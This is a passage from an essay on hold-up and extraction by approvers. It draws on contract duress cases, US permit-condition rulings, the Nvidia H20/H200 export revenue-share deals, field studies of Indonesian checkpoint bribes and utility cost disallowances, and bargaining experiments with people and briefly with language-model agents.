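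American law has since put more weight on the last question. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods, lets parties change a contract without new consideration. Under its official comments, a change extorted without a legitimate commercial reason has no effect. In 1974 the Rhode Island Supreme Court took a similar approach to services when it let a refuse collector in Newport keep an extra $10,000 a year, because the city had grown more than anyone expected and had freely agreed to pay. On this approach the ice company has a decent case because its crop had failed, but Austin has a poor one because the opinion mentions no rise in its costs.

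Urgency alone is not duress. In *Hackley v. Headley*, a debtor refused to pay unless the creditor accepted less than the creditor claimed, and the creditor agreed because he needed cash at once. The court refused to undo the deal. It said that otherwise a contract's validity would depend on how desperate one side was, and nobody could safely deal with a person in great need.

This makes the law of duress a poor fit for approvers. The trader on the quay could probably answer the questions about other inspectors, lawsuits and prompt complaint, but would struggle to show that delay alone was a wrongful threat. The request for cheap canteen fish reveals that the inspector was using the delay to extract a concession.

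### Conditions on permits

Under the Supreme Court's rules for building permits, courts directly examine what the official asked for. The rules rest on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. An authority that wanted a strip of someone's land for a footpath would normally have to buy it, but it might try to get the strip for nothing by requiring the owner to hand it over in return for a building permit.

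James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a bungalow on the California coast with a larger house. The California Coastal Commission agreed, on condition that they let the public walk along the beach behind it. The Commission mainly objected that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that the Commission could have limited the house's height, or even required a public viewing spot on the property, because both would have dealt with the view. But a path for people already on the beach would not improve the view from the road. The Court said a permit condition becomes "an out-and-out plan of extortion" when it has no "essential nexus" with the reason for refusing the permit.

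*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing supply store in Oregon and pave its car park. The city asked for about a tenth of her land, partly for public open space beside a creek that flooded and partly for a cycle path. Both requests were related to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger store brings more traffic. But the city had not explained why the open space had to be public, and had said only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic. The Court required "rough proportionality", which means the authority must show, for the particular project, that the condition matches the harm in kind and amount, though it need not make an exact calculation.

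In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that these rules also apply when officials demand money and when they refuse a permit because the owner rejected a demand. Officials could otherwise have used either method to avoid the rules. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of a mostly wetland property in Florida and offered to leave the rest undeveloped. The water district wanted him either to build on only one acre or to pay for work on public wetlands miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The Court explained that owners are vulnerable to such demands because a permit is often worth much more than what the authority asks for.

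In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a Californian had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to get a permit for a small prefabricated house. The fee came from a schedule published by the county's elected board, so the county had not singled him out. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a permit condition isn't exempt from the constitutional tests for such conditions just because a legislature wrote it. The Court did not decide how closely a fee set by schedule has to match the effects of each project.

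The *Sheetz* fee shows how extraction differs from hold-up. George Sheetz could have looked up the charge before he spent anything, so it was not a hold-up, but it could still have been out of proportion to the traffic from one small house. The Nollans were only leasing their lot, with an option to buy, when they applied. Most of what the Commission could have taken from them therefore came from its power to refuse the permit, not from money they had already spent. The tests rule out unrelated and excessive demands whether or not the owner has already spent money.

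On the quay, they would rule out the request for canteen fish and a demand that the trader pay for refrigeration throughout the port because one box was warm. An approver who had to write down the harm each condition addresses would find it harder to ask for favours.

But the tests have drawbacks. In her *Koontz* dissent, Justice Kagan warned that officials who could be sued over any suggestion might simply refuse applications, and owners would lose the chance to fix flawed projects. Enforcing the tests is also very slow. Koontz applied in 1994 and died before his son won in the Supreme Court. And the tests don't help an owner when an official stalls without demanding a concession.

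### The H20 licence

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, designed weaker ones that stayed within the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia already had H20 stock and orders with suppliers that it could not cancel. It first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, then recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

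About three months later, the administration reversed its policy (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). President Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked for 20 percent in return for his approval and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

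The government's reasons for granting the licences do not explain the payment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China an older chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and Trump called the H20 obsolete. Any danger the chip posed in Chinese hands was the same whether or not the Treasury received 15 percent. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected on this basis, saying that the country should not gamble with its security to raise revenue.

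The legal objections are also serious. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods sold. The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that a voluntary payment is not a tax. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed Nvidia's top lawyer thought the arrangement illegal, though this is a politician's summary of another person's view. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but it still needs the government to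 approve its future licences.

The dispute has since moved to a stronger chip, the H200. Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. This time the government structured its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes how H200 chips bound for China first enter the United States for independent testing, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

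Other conditions fit the government's stated concerns much better. Sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers for domestic use, buyers must go through compliance checks, and exports may not reduce the supply available to American firms. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions with Nvidia, which asked Chinese customers for comments and passed them on to the department. The department replied that discussing conditions with applicants is longstanding practice and that the result protected national security. Such bargaining can be ordinary adjustment, since an applicant often knows which conditions are workable.

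By late 2026 the chips also needed Beijing's consent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, and argues that the deliveries came too late because domestic chips had already taken the market. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but said it was no longer shipping them.

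### Was it a hold-up?

The H20 payment meets the four conditions for hold-up at least in part. Nvidia had already sunk money into chips it had designed for China. The chips' salvage value was well above zero, since Nvidia could reuse some materials and sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but most of the stock had no other good use. No other government could grant the licence. The approver stood to gain because the money was to go to the Treasury.

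The condition about terms is less clearly met. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with published limits, but nobody had promised to keep those limits in place. Licence fees had been banned by law since 2018, but the ban, like the trader's right to prompt inspection, depended on someone able and willing to enforce it.

Even if all four conditions hold, they show only that the government was in a position to hold up Nvidia. The government may have been charging for its veto, which it could have done before Nvidia made any chips. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make. Before making it, Nvidia would give up as much as $60 for permission to sell it. With the chip already made and no other buyer, Nvidia would give up nearly all of the $100. A demand for $15 is far below both limits. The 60 percent margin in this example is not extreme for Nvidia, whose gross margin was about 71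 percent in the quarter of the H20 charge, excluding that charge. Nvidia would probably have accepted the same terms with no chips in stock, and the 15 percent covered future chips as well as existing ones.

The H200 case supports the same conclusion. Nvidia sells that chip worldwide, so it had sunk much less into it specifically for China, yet the government asked for a larger share of revenue than it had for the H20. Huang testified that Trump first asked for 50 percent, that Huang suggested 15, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25. If the government's power had come mainly from sunk costs, the H20 would probably have carried the higher charge. The comparison is imperfect because the H200 is also more powerful and valuable. Still, "extraction by an approver" describes the revenue share better than "hold-up", though hold-up played a smaller part for the chips Nvidia had already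 made.

Beijing's conduct is harder to classify. It gives or withholds consent only after the chips have been made, licensed and shipped as far as Hong Kong, and they lose value as newer ones appear. This puts it in a strong position to demand concessions, but no such demand has been reported. China also has its own reason to refuse the chips on the merits, because it wants its companies to buy domestic ones.

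### The settlements nobody hears about

These records are good evidence of how a demand works. Loral's letter to Austin describes its failed search for other suppliers, and Goebel's testimony gives the hours until the beer would spoil. But the records are almost no evidence of how often such demands occur, because a dispute reaches a court only if the victim resists or later feels safe enough to complain. Loral waited a year because it feared another stoppage. A company that expected to need Austin's gears indefinitely might never have sued, and $22,250 would not have been worth a lawsuit to many firms. Koontz's case exists because he refused the district's terms, whereas an owner who accepted them would have looked like a satisfied applicant.

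The bargaining behind public decisions can also stay largely hidden. Trump's opening demand for 50 percent became widely known a year after the deal, when Congress published an interview that Huang gave under oath (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Huang's account still had gaps, as the title of WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) suggests. Lawmakers also asked him about $25 million that Nvidia gave towards Trump's White House ballroom a month before the H200 decision. Huang said the two were unrelated. The donation could have been a concession, but the timing alone can't show that it was.

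Published cases also overrepresent unusual events, because lawyers and journalists write about demands that are large, crude or made by famous people. Estimating how often hold-up happens requires records kept whether or not anyone complains, such as regulators' rulings on which costs a utility may recover from its customers.

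## Field data on contracts, road checkpoints and utility investments

Economists have looked for hold-up outside the courts by studying the terms of supply contracts, watching truck drivers pay officials, and comparing how utilities invested after a regulator refused to let one of them recover its costs.

### How firms protect themselves

A firm that fears hold-up should take more precautions when it has more to lose. Paul Joskow tested this in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), using nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. Some power stations stand next to the mine that supplies them. Such a plant would have to pay a lot to bring in coal from elsewhere, and the mine may have no good way to ship to other customers, so each side could hold up the other once the plant and mine are built.

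Joskow found that the contracts for these plants ran more than ten years longer than otherwise similar ones. Contracts were also longer when the utility bought more coal each year, and when the coal came from the western United States, where utilities had fewer mines and transport routes to choose from. The theory predicts this pattern because longer contracts give the parties fewer occasions to reopen the terms.

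The differences in contract length that Joskow found reflect what firms feared, and they don't show that hold-up actually happened. He would have found the same differences if long contracts had prevented every hold-up. A utility that plans to burn one mine's coal for thirty years might also want a long contract just to make planning easier.

Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder came closer to the problem of urgent approvals in *The Costs of Organization* (1991), because they measured how much timing mattered. They studied which of 74 components and tasks in naval shipbuilding the shipbuilder handled itself and which it subcontracted. Managers rated how important it was for each item to be on schedule. Shipbuilders do much of their work in a fixed order, so a late subcontractor can leave a whole yard waiting. This dependence on timing, called temporal specificity, can arise without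 any specialized equipment, even for a simple part that many other firms could have made with enough notice.

The shipbuilder was more likely to keep work in-house when its timing was important, which supports the idea that firms organize themselves to guard against delay. But a disorganized subcontractor idles the yard as much as one holding out for more money, and the shipbuilder would take the same precaution against both. The managers who rated the importance of timing also knew which work the company already did itself, and this could have influenced their ratings.

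We can't tell from either study how often hold-up happens or how much the victim loses, because the firms that worried most about it had already taken precautions. Those precautions also don't carry over well to approvals, since a trader who has trouble with a port inspector can't take over the port the way a shipbuilder can take over a subcontractor's work.

### Watching the payments

Measuring how much approvers take requires observing the investor's payments directly, so Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, put surveyors in trucks. Between November 2005 and July 2006, the surveyors rode on 304 trips to and from Aceh, an Indonesian province where a thirty-year civil war had just ended, and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. The surveyors didn't stand out because truck drivers normally travel with an assistant.

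Observing bribes directly was worth the trouble, because 12 drivers interviewed just after a trip reported paying, on average, more than twice what surveyors had seen on 40 trips around that time. Drivers received a fixed sum for expenses on the road and kept what was left. This gave them a reason to exaggerate bribes to their bosses and to keep the real payments low, even with a surveyor watching.

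Illegal payments came to about $40 a trip, which was 13 percent of the trip's cost and more than the driver and assistant together earned from it.

At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over between $0.55 and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. The officer turned down the offer and asked for more only 13 percent of the time. Drivers who didn't pay risked a beating, a long delay, or a ticket that would make them miss several days' work to go to court.

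Officers hardly ever claimed to have a reason for the charge, mentioning a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments at checkpoints. This makes the data unusually easy to interpret, because there was almost never a complaint whose honesty had to be assessed. The judges in the salmon and gear cases had to make that assessment, and most permit conditions raise the same question.

At the weigh stations, by contrast, most trucks were well over the legal weight, and nearly all of their drivers paid to avoid the penalty. Those payments mostly bought permission for trucks that didn't qualify, which is ordinary bribery and not hold-up. But the drivers of two-thirds of the trucks within the limit paid too.

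### Why the last checkpoint should get the most

A truck has to pass every checkpoint to deliver its load, so each officer along the route is an approver. Olken and Barron's model shows why officers near the destination should be able to extract more than those near the start.

Suppose a load is worth 100 on delivery and nothing if it gets stuck on the way. There are three checkpoints, and each officer takes a tenth of what the driver stands to gain by getting past. The calculation starts at the end of the road:

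1. At the third checkpoint, the driver is one payment away from 100, so the officer takes 10.
2. At the second, the driver knows that 10 will go to the third officer. Only 90 is at stake, and the officer takes 9.
3. At the first, the driver expects to pay 19 later on. That leaves 81 at stake, and the officer takes 8.10.

The money the driver has already paid doesn't reduce what the third officer can demand. All three officers bargain equally well, and the last one gets the most only because the driver has nobody left to pay after him. In general, an officer with bargaining share b and k checkpoints left after his gets b(1 − b)^k of the load's value.

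Olken and Barron used trips in both directions to test whether the same checkpoint charged more when it came later in the trip. A checkpoint just outside Medan, the big city at one end of both roads they studied, comes near the end of the journey for a truck arriving from Aceh and near the beginning for a truck leaving Medan. Comparing different checkpoints could be misleading, because a post near the city might charge more if it has more officers or greedier ones. Olken and Barron also allowed for differences between trips, so that a truck that paid more everywhere because its load was valuable wouldn't distort the result.

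On the 637-kilometre road between Medan and Meulaboh, payments rose by about 16 percent from the start of a trip to the end, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 26 percent. On the road between Medan and Banda Aceh, the estimate was a fall of about 16 percent, but the range runs from a fall of 46 percent to a rise of 30 percent, so these data are too imprecise to contradict the result from the first road.

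Olken and Barron suggest two reasons for the difference. The Banda Aceh road passes through other cities, so an officer could not be sure how far a truck was going. It also had fewer checkpoints, 11 on an average trip compared with 27, which makes the predicted rise smaller.

The comparison in both directions rules out many other explanations, but not all those that depend on how close a driver is to home. By the last few checkpoints, a driver knows how much of his expense money is left and may spend it more freely. He may also be tired after about 35 hours on the road and less willing to argue. I think hold-up is still the most natural explanation, because the theory predicted the rise before anyone looked for it. But support from one road out of two is modest, and a 16 percent rise on a payment of under a dollar is small.

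Better evidence that officers were bargaining, rather than collecting a fixed toll, comes from their guns. Drivers paid about 17 percent more when an officer had a gun visible, and about 5 percent more for each additional officer at the checkpoint. Haggling was also more common when a gun was visible. Olken and Barron found no increase in payments at a checkpoint when an officer at the next one had a gun. This suggests that drivers were not paying more for protection on dangerous stretches of road, since the danger would be much the same a few kilometres on.

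### Half of one percent

In the model, each payment exceeds the one before it by a proportion roughly equal to the officer's bargaining share. A rise of 16 percent over about 27 checkpoints is about half a percent at each. Taken literally, this means an armed officer who could stop the truck got about 0.5 percent of what was at stake. If the share had been a tenth, as in the example above, the last of 27 payments would have been about 15 times the first.

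Olken and Barron call this low figure a puzzle. Officers may hold back because they meet the same drivers repeatedly and want to keep the traffic coming. In the larger of two samples, drivers paid about 5 percent less for each extra trip they made a month, but the difference nearly vanished in the smaller sample. The troop withdrawal also allowed a direct test. If this explanation is right, an officer whose checkpoint is about to close should raise the price, like the inspector who is about to move to another port. Olken and Barron found no sign that officers did so.

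Another possibility is that the officers were threatening less than the model assumes. In the model, an officer who doesn't reach a deal confiscates the load. If a truck carries ten tons worth $600 a ton, half a percent of the load's value is $30, but drivers on the Meulaboh road paid about 85 cents. If that was half a percent of the amount at stake, the amount was about $170, which looks more like the cost of a few lost days than the value of a cargo.

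This also affects the estimate of the bargaining share. If an officer can only delay a truck, the driver will have to pay at the later checkpoints whether or not he pays at this one. The later payments then don't affect what he would give to avoid the delay, so payments should hardly rise along the road. Payments could therefore be nearly flat even if officers took a fair-sized share of the small loss they could threaten. So the 0.5 percent is a poor guide to what other approvers could take, particularly those whose refusal would destroy the whole investment.

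### Cargo, urgency and an earlier draft

The Aceh data would be even more useful if they showed that drivers paid more when their cargo was urgent. Olken and Barron (2007) raised this possibility in a draft of *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, where they reported higher payments on farm produce and suggested that it may be more sensitive to delay than other cargo.

The evidence for this is weak. The draft reports that trucks carrying farm produce paid roughly 10 percent more, and the published article reports roughly 11 percent, but neither difference is statistically significant. The article leaves out the remark about time. According to the draft, the produce coming from Meulaboh was mainly rubber, which keeps much better than fish, so even a clear difference would have provided little evidence about temporal specificity.

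The main hold-up results, including the 16 percent, the 17 percent and the bargaining share of 0.5 percent, are the same in both versions. The article has somewhat stronger evidence that officers charged according to a truck's cargo. Drivers whose loads were worth twice as much per ton paid about 5 percent more, and drivers carrying steel paid nearly 50 percent more than those carrying the baseline cargo. Much of the steel was of doubtful legality, so its drivers had more to fear from a close inspection. An approver's power can come from what an inspection would find, as well as from the cost of delay.

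### More approvers, higher total

Under the peace agreement of August 2005, the Indonesian government withdrew nearly 32,000 of the 55,000 soldiers and police in Aceh, including many who had run the checkpoints. Checkpoints on the Aceh part of the Meulaboh road fell from about 31 per trip to two or three. The road continues into North Sumatra province, where the government did not withdraw any soldiers or police.

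The officers in North Sumatra raised the price at each remaining checkpoint by roughly 6 to 9 percent for every 10 percent drop in the number of checkpoints on the whole road. In interviews before the withdrawal, drivers had reported stopping at 90 checkpoints on average, and afterwards they stopped at 18. With unchanged prices, their total payments would have fallen by 80 percent. Using their smallest estimate of the price increase, Olken and Barron calculate that total payments fell by only 51 percent.

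Approvers who set their fees separately charge so much that they collect less in total than a single approver would. Suppose the number of traders who use a road is 100 minus the total in fees that each trader must pay. A single inspector earns the most by charging 50, which brings 50 traders and an income of 2,500. If four inspectors set their fees independently, each charges 20. The total is then 80, only 20 traders come, and the inspectors together collect 1,600. Their fees are too high because each inspector ignores the income the other three lose when a higher fee drives traders away.

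This happens even if all four inspectors post their fees before anyone sets out, so it is not hold-up. But it adds to the problem for an investor who needs several signatures. If one approver drops out, the others can ask for more.

A single commander who wanted a fixed total from the road would also have officers raise the price at each remaining checkpoint when others closed. In the draft, Olken and Barron concluded that officers set prices separately. In the article, they say that the price increases in North Sumatra can't show whether officers did so, although their comparison of districts within Aceh still supports separate pricing.

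When someone coordinates the charges, payments may not be visible at the checkpoint. In a pilot survey on the road between Jakarta and Bandung, on Java, Olken and Barron found that truckers made most of their payments monthly, to police officials and associated criminal groups, so surveyors in the trucks would have seen few officers asking for money.

On one route in the main study, drivers could also pay part of their bribes before leaving, by buying a dated coupon for about $16 from a criminal organization in Medan. At the weigh station in Gebang, a driver with a coupon paid a flat $5.50, no matter how overweight the truck was. The deal was corrupt and encouraged heavier loads, but for the driver it worked like a fee fixed in advance.

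Publicity may also have reduced the number of checkpoints. In April 2006 the researchers announced their first results, and Aceh's provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks later the police raided one of the illegal checkpoints, and the number in Aceh dropped by more than a quarter. The researchers' estimates of this effect vary with the method, and the timing alone can't prove that the publicity caused the drop.

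The 304 trips are not a random sample of Indonesian trucking, because the surveyors rode only with firms that agreed to take part and left out empty trucks and aid convoys. The setting was also extreme, with armed men collecting money on a road through an area where a war had just ended. The patterns in who paid more are more likely to hold elsewhere than the amounts paid.

### Reviewing a power station after it is built

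Regulators who review a utility's spending have lawful authority and publish long explanations, so economists cannot tell just by watching them work whether they are exploiting sunk costs.

An American electric utility usually builds a power station first, then asks a state commission to let it recover the cost through customers' bills. By the time the commission decides, the utility cannot move the station and few others would want to buy it. Commissioners also stand to gain from refusing, because voters like low bills.

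Commissions have mainly used two tests. In a prudence review, the commission judges whether the utility's decisions were reasonable given what its managers knew at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, it checks whether the plant serves customers. Suppose a utility starts building a plant when every forecast shows growing demand, spends $1 billion, and abandons the project when the growth doesn't come. It recovers the full $1 billion under a pure prudence test but nothing under a strict used-and-useful test. If the utility had instead finished the plant but wasted $300 million by starting construction before completing the design, a commission applying the prudence test would disallow the $300 million and let the utility recover the rest.

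The prudence test is much closer to a refusal on the merits, because a careful manager can pass it. The other test makes the utility bear the risk of events it couldn't control. That can still be fair if everyone knows the rule before construction starts and investors earn enough on successful plants to cover the failed ones. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania refuse to charge customers for cancelled nuclear plants, even though the utilities had been prudent. A commission would be holding up its utilities, however, if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors carried the losses from bad investments and missed the gains from good ones. The Court warned that a state that did this could face serious constitutional objections.

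The large refusals by commissions to let utilities recover their costs came in the 1980s. Guthrie (2005), in *Regulating Infrastructure*, recounts that utilities had started many nuclear plants in the 1970s because they expected expensive oil and fast-growing demand. Neither expectation came true, many plants went far over budget, and some weren't finished until the late 1980s. Commissions let the utilities recover only part of the cost. The refusals, known as disallowances, totaled about $19 billion, and utilities afterwards cancelled many of the other nuclear plants they had planned.

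This is consistent with hold-up on a national scale, followed by the fall in investment that the theory predicts, but there are other possible explanations. Cheap oil and slow demand would have led utilities to cancel plants even under the most generous commission, and a utility whose costs ran far over budget may have managed the project badly.

### Did the neighbours take fright?

Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, separated these explanations by looking at the investments of all utilities under the same regulator, including those that had not suffered a disallowance.

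Suppose a commission regulates three utilities and refuses to let one of them recover $500 million of its costs. If the commission was taking advantage of money already spent, the other two should become more reluctant to invest, because they have learned that it could do the same to them. If it was punishing bad management, the other two have no new reason to worry, as long as they run their own projects well.

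Lyon and Mayo found little evidence that the disallowances were opportunistic, even though the conditions for hold-up were nearly ideal, with huge sunk costs, a single approver, a vague standard and a public that wanted lower bills. They concluded that regulators had mostly wanted to punish particular utilities for poor management. This suggests that an approver who could hold up an investor can refuse a very large sum and still be doing the job properly.

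However, the test depends on how the neighbouring utilities reacted, and they might not have reacted much even to real opportunism. A utility has a legal duty to serve its customers, so it may have to keep building whatever it thinks of the commission. It may also have distrusted the commission for years, in which case a disallowance would not change its managers' plans.

A commission might also have treated nuclear plants as a special case, so a neighbour that burned coal could have felt safe even if the commission had been unfair to the nuclear owner. Neighbours with nuclear projects would have had more reason to be afraid, but their reaction would be harder to interpret because many nuclear projects had similar overruns, and their owners could have feared an honest prudence review as much as a dishonest one.

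The test also doesn't show that each disallowance was the right size. A commission could have had good grounds to punish a badly run utility but still disallowed more than the mismanagement had cost. Neighbouring utilities would have kept investing if they thought that only bad managers ran this risk.

Lyon and Mayo point out that regulated firms can be opportunistic too. A utility may let its costs run up because it expects the commission to pay for a plant that customers need. If commissions had promised in advance to accept every bill, they would have removed the danger of hold-up but made overspending more likely. Prudence reviews give utilities a reason to control their costs, and Lyon and Mayo's evidence suggests that commissions used them mostly for that purpose.

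Regulators had a chance to take even more when they opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s. Guthrie cites estimates that competition could leave utilities unable to recover $100 billion to $200 billion of past costs at the new, lower prices. The federal regulator could have let the utilities' shareholders bear the loss. Instead it confirmed that utilities could recover "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" costs from customers who left for another supplier. This regulator was separate from the state commissions of the 1980s, so its restraint is not evidence of theirs, but it is another case in which an approver could have taken a large sunk investment and did not.

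Telephone companies offer some evidence of what happens when a regulator gives up power over future investments. A 1996 law made local telephone companies lease their networks to competitors at prices set by state regulators. Guthrie reports a widespread view that these prices were so low that competitors could profit more by leasing than by building their own networks. In 2003 the federal regulator announced that the companies would not have to share new fibre-optic networks, and a court upheld this in March 2004. The companies soon said they would invest more, and in July Verizon, one of the largest, announced plans for a new fibre network.

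Investors who had feared for their returns would behave like this once the danger had passed. But Verizon also wanted to compete with cable companies for television and internet customers, which might have been reason enough to build. Announcing a network also costs less than building one, and the companies had an interest in showing regulators that the exemption was a good idea.

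## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

Court records and checkpoint payments rarely show how much each side would have lost from a refusal. In a laboratory, experimenters set those losses themselves, so they can compare what people do with what a purely selfish person would do. People generally hold each other up less, and invest more, than economic models of selfish players predict. In October 2026, researchers repeated one of these experiments with language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to make decisions on someone's behalf. The agents invested only where the economic models predict a selfish player would.

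### One investment under four sets of terms

The laboratory study of option contracts by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had 960 participants. A seller could spend 8 euros to adapt a product for one buyer. The product was worth 10 to the buyer without the adaptation, 22 with it, and nothing to anyone else, so adapting created a net gain of 4. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted, but the price could not depend on it. Each pair played once.

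The seller is in the trader's position and the buyer in the inspector's, since the buyer can name a price after the seller has spent the 8. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists how often people invested under four sets of terms. A pair counts as investing only if both sides took part and the seller adapted.

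| Terms | After the seller's decision | Prediction | Pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it | No investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Fixed price | The sale goes through at 15 | No investment | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Option | The buyer may buy at 15, and otherwise there is no sale | Investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15 or offer another price instead | No investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) |

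The predictions come from backward induction, which works out the last move first and assumes everyone does whatever earns them the most. With no contract, the buyer can offer almost nothing once the seller has spent the 8, so the seller doesn't adapt.

With a fixed price, the seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts the product, so it has no reason to spend the 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign. The option works because the buyer will use it only if the product is adapted. The seller therefore spends 8, receives 15 and earns 7. But if the buyer can decline the option and then offer 1, the seller is no better off than with no contract.

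The result for the option is close to the prediction, but the other three rates should have been zero.

Fairness protects an investor only when the other side counts money already spent, and sellers who adapted with no contract were relying on the buyer to do so. A buyer who simply splits the value equally pays 11 for an adapted product, which leaves the seller 3 after costs. The same buyer would pay 5 for an unadapted one, so the seller would do better not to adapt. If the buyer also takes the seller's cost into account, the price is 15 and each side gains 7, so adapting is worthwhile.

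Under the fixed price, the buyer has to trust the seller. In nearly a quarter of the pairs, the buyer agreed to pay 15 without knowing what would arrive, and the seller then spent 8 despite having nothing to gain.

The renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points over no contract, although a selfish buyer would ignore the option. The effect is probably real, but with samples of this size, a rough calculation puts it anywhere between 8 and 43 points.

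### A price the buyer is free to ignore

Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the renegotiable option might have helped because the contract served as a reference point. They argue that a general taste for fairness doesn't explain the result, because in standard models of such preferences people should invest equally often with this option and with no contract. The buyer can set the price afterwards in both cases.

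*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who get less than that perform grudgingly, a response Hart and Moore call shading.

Suppose a buyer declines the option and offers 6 for an adapted product. Without a contract, the seller might accept 6 because it is better than nothing. A seller whose contract mentions 15 may be angry enough to refuse, even though refusing costs the seller another 6. The buyer would earn 7 by using the option. Offering 6 would earn the buyer 16 if the seller accepts and nothing otherwise, so the low offer is worth the risk only if the seller is at least 44 percent likely to accept. If buyers fear a refusal, sellers can invest with more confidence. A seller who expects either 15 or almost nothing should adapt the product if the chance of getting 15 is above about 53 percent.

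The party with the power to hold up the other may also feel bound by the earlier terms. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, compared bargaining over an existing contract with equivalent bargaining without one, and found that markups were 45 percent lower when a contract existed. An inspector who has agreed to a fee of 20 might therefore hesitate to ask for 40, even if nobody could enforce the original fee.

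Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested shading in an experiment published in 2011. A buyer chose between a contract with a single price and one with a price range, and sellers competed for the contract in an auction. Chance then decided whether the winner's costs were high or low. The seller could shade by delivering low quality instead of normal quality, although this cost the seller slightly more. Sellers often did this under contracts with a price range, but much less often when competition had fixed the price. But with a fixed price, the two sides could not trade when costs turned out to be high.

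A port that set its fee at "between 10 and 40" would risk causing the same resentment. A trader who expected to pay 10 but had to pay 40 by supplying the canteen with cheap fish could send it the worst fish in the load.

These early tests had no informal agreements and no renegotiation. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder acknowledged this in *How do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* and added both, because they are common in real trading relationships.

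Hoppe and Schmitz's result also has a simpler explanation. The contract price of 15 happens to give each side a gain of 7. A buyer who wants to be fair might see either 11 or 15 as fair, and the contract may just settle which one. The investment rates alone can't show whether this or a feeling of entitlement explains the result.

### Promises and threats

People also restrain themselves because of what they have said. Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), had students at the Stockholm School of Economics play a simpler game. A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor, then worth seven or eight dollars, to create 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor invested.

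In some sessions, nobody could send a message. In others, either the buyer could write to the seller before the investment, or the seller could send a message with the decision to invest.

| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer | Investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 49 | −13 |
| Seller | 33 | 64% | 63 | −6 |
| Buyer | 30 | 53% | 70 | 9 |

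Without messages, the most common offer was 80, which repays the seller's investment of 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. Buyers who offered 80 were counting the seller's sunk cost, as a fair buyer would have to do in Hoppe and Schmitz's game. But only 4 of 14 buyers offered that amount, and the average offer did not cover the seller's cost. The sellers who received the three lowest offers rejected them and lost their whole investment.

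Sellers mostly used their messages to threaten, and buyers used theirs to promise. Buyers always kept their promises. Sellers rarely carried out their threats, and some accepted offers of 30 or 40 at a loss. Sellers who invested made money on average only when the buyer had been able to promise. Investment increased by a statistically significant amount when sellers could write, but the increase when buyers could write might have been due to chance.

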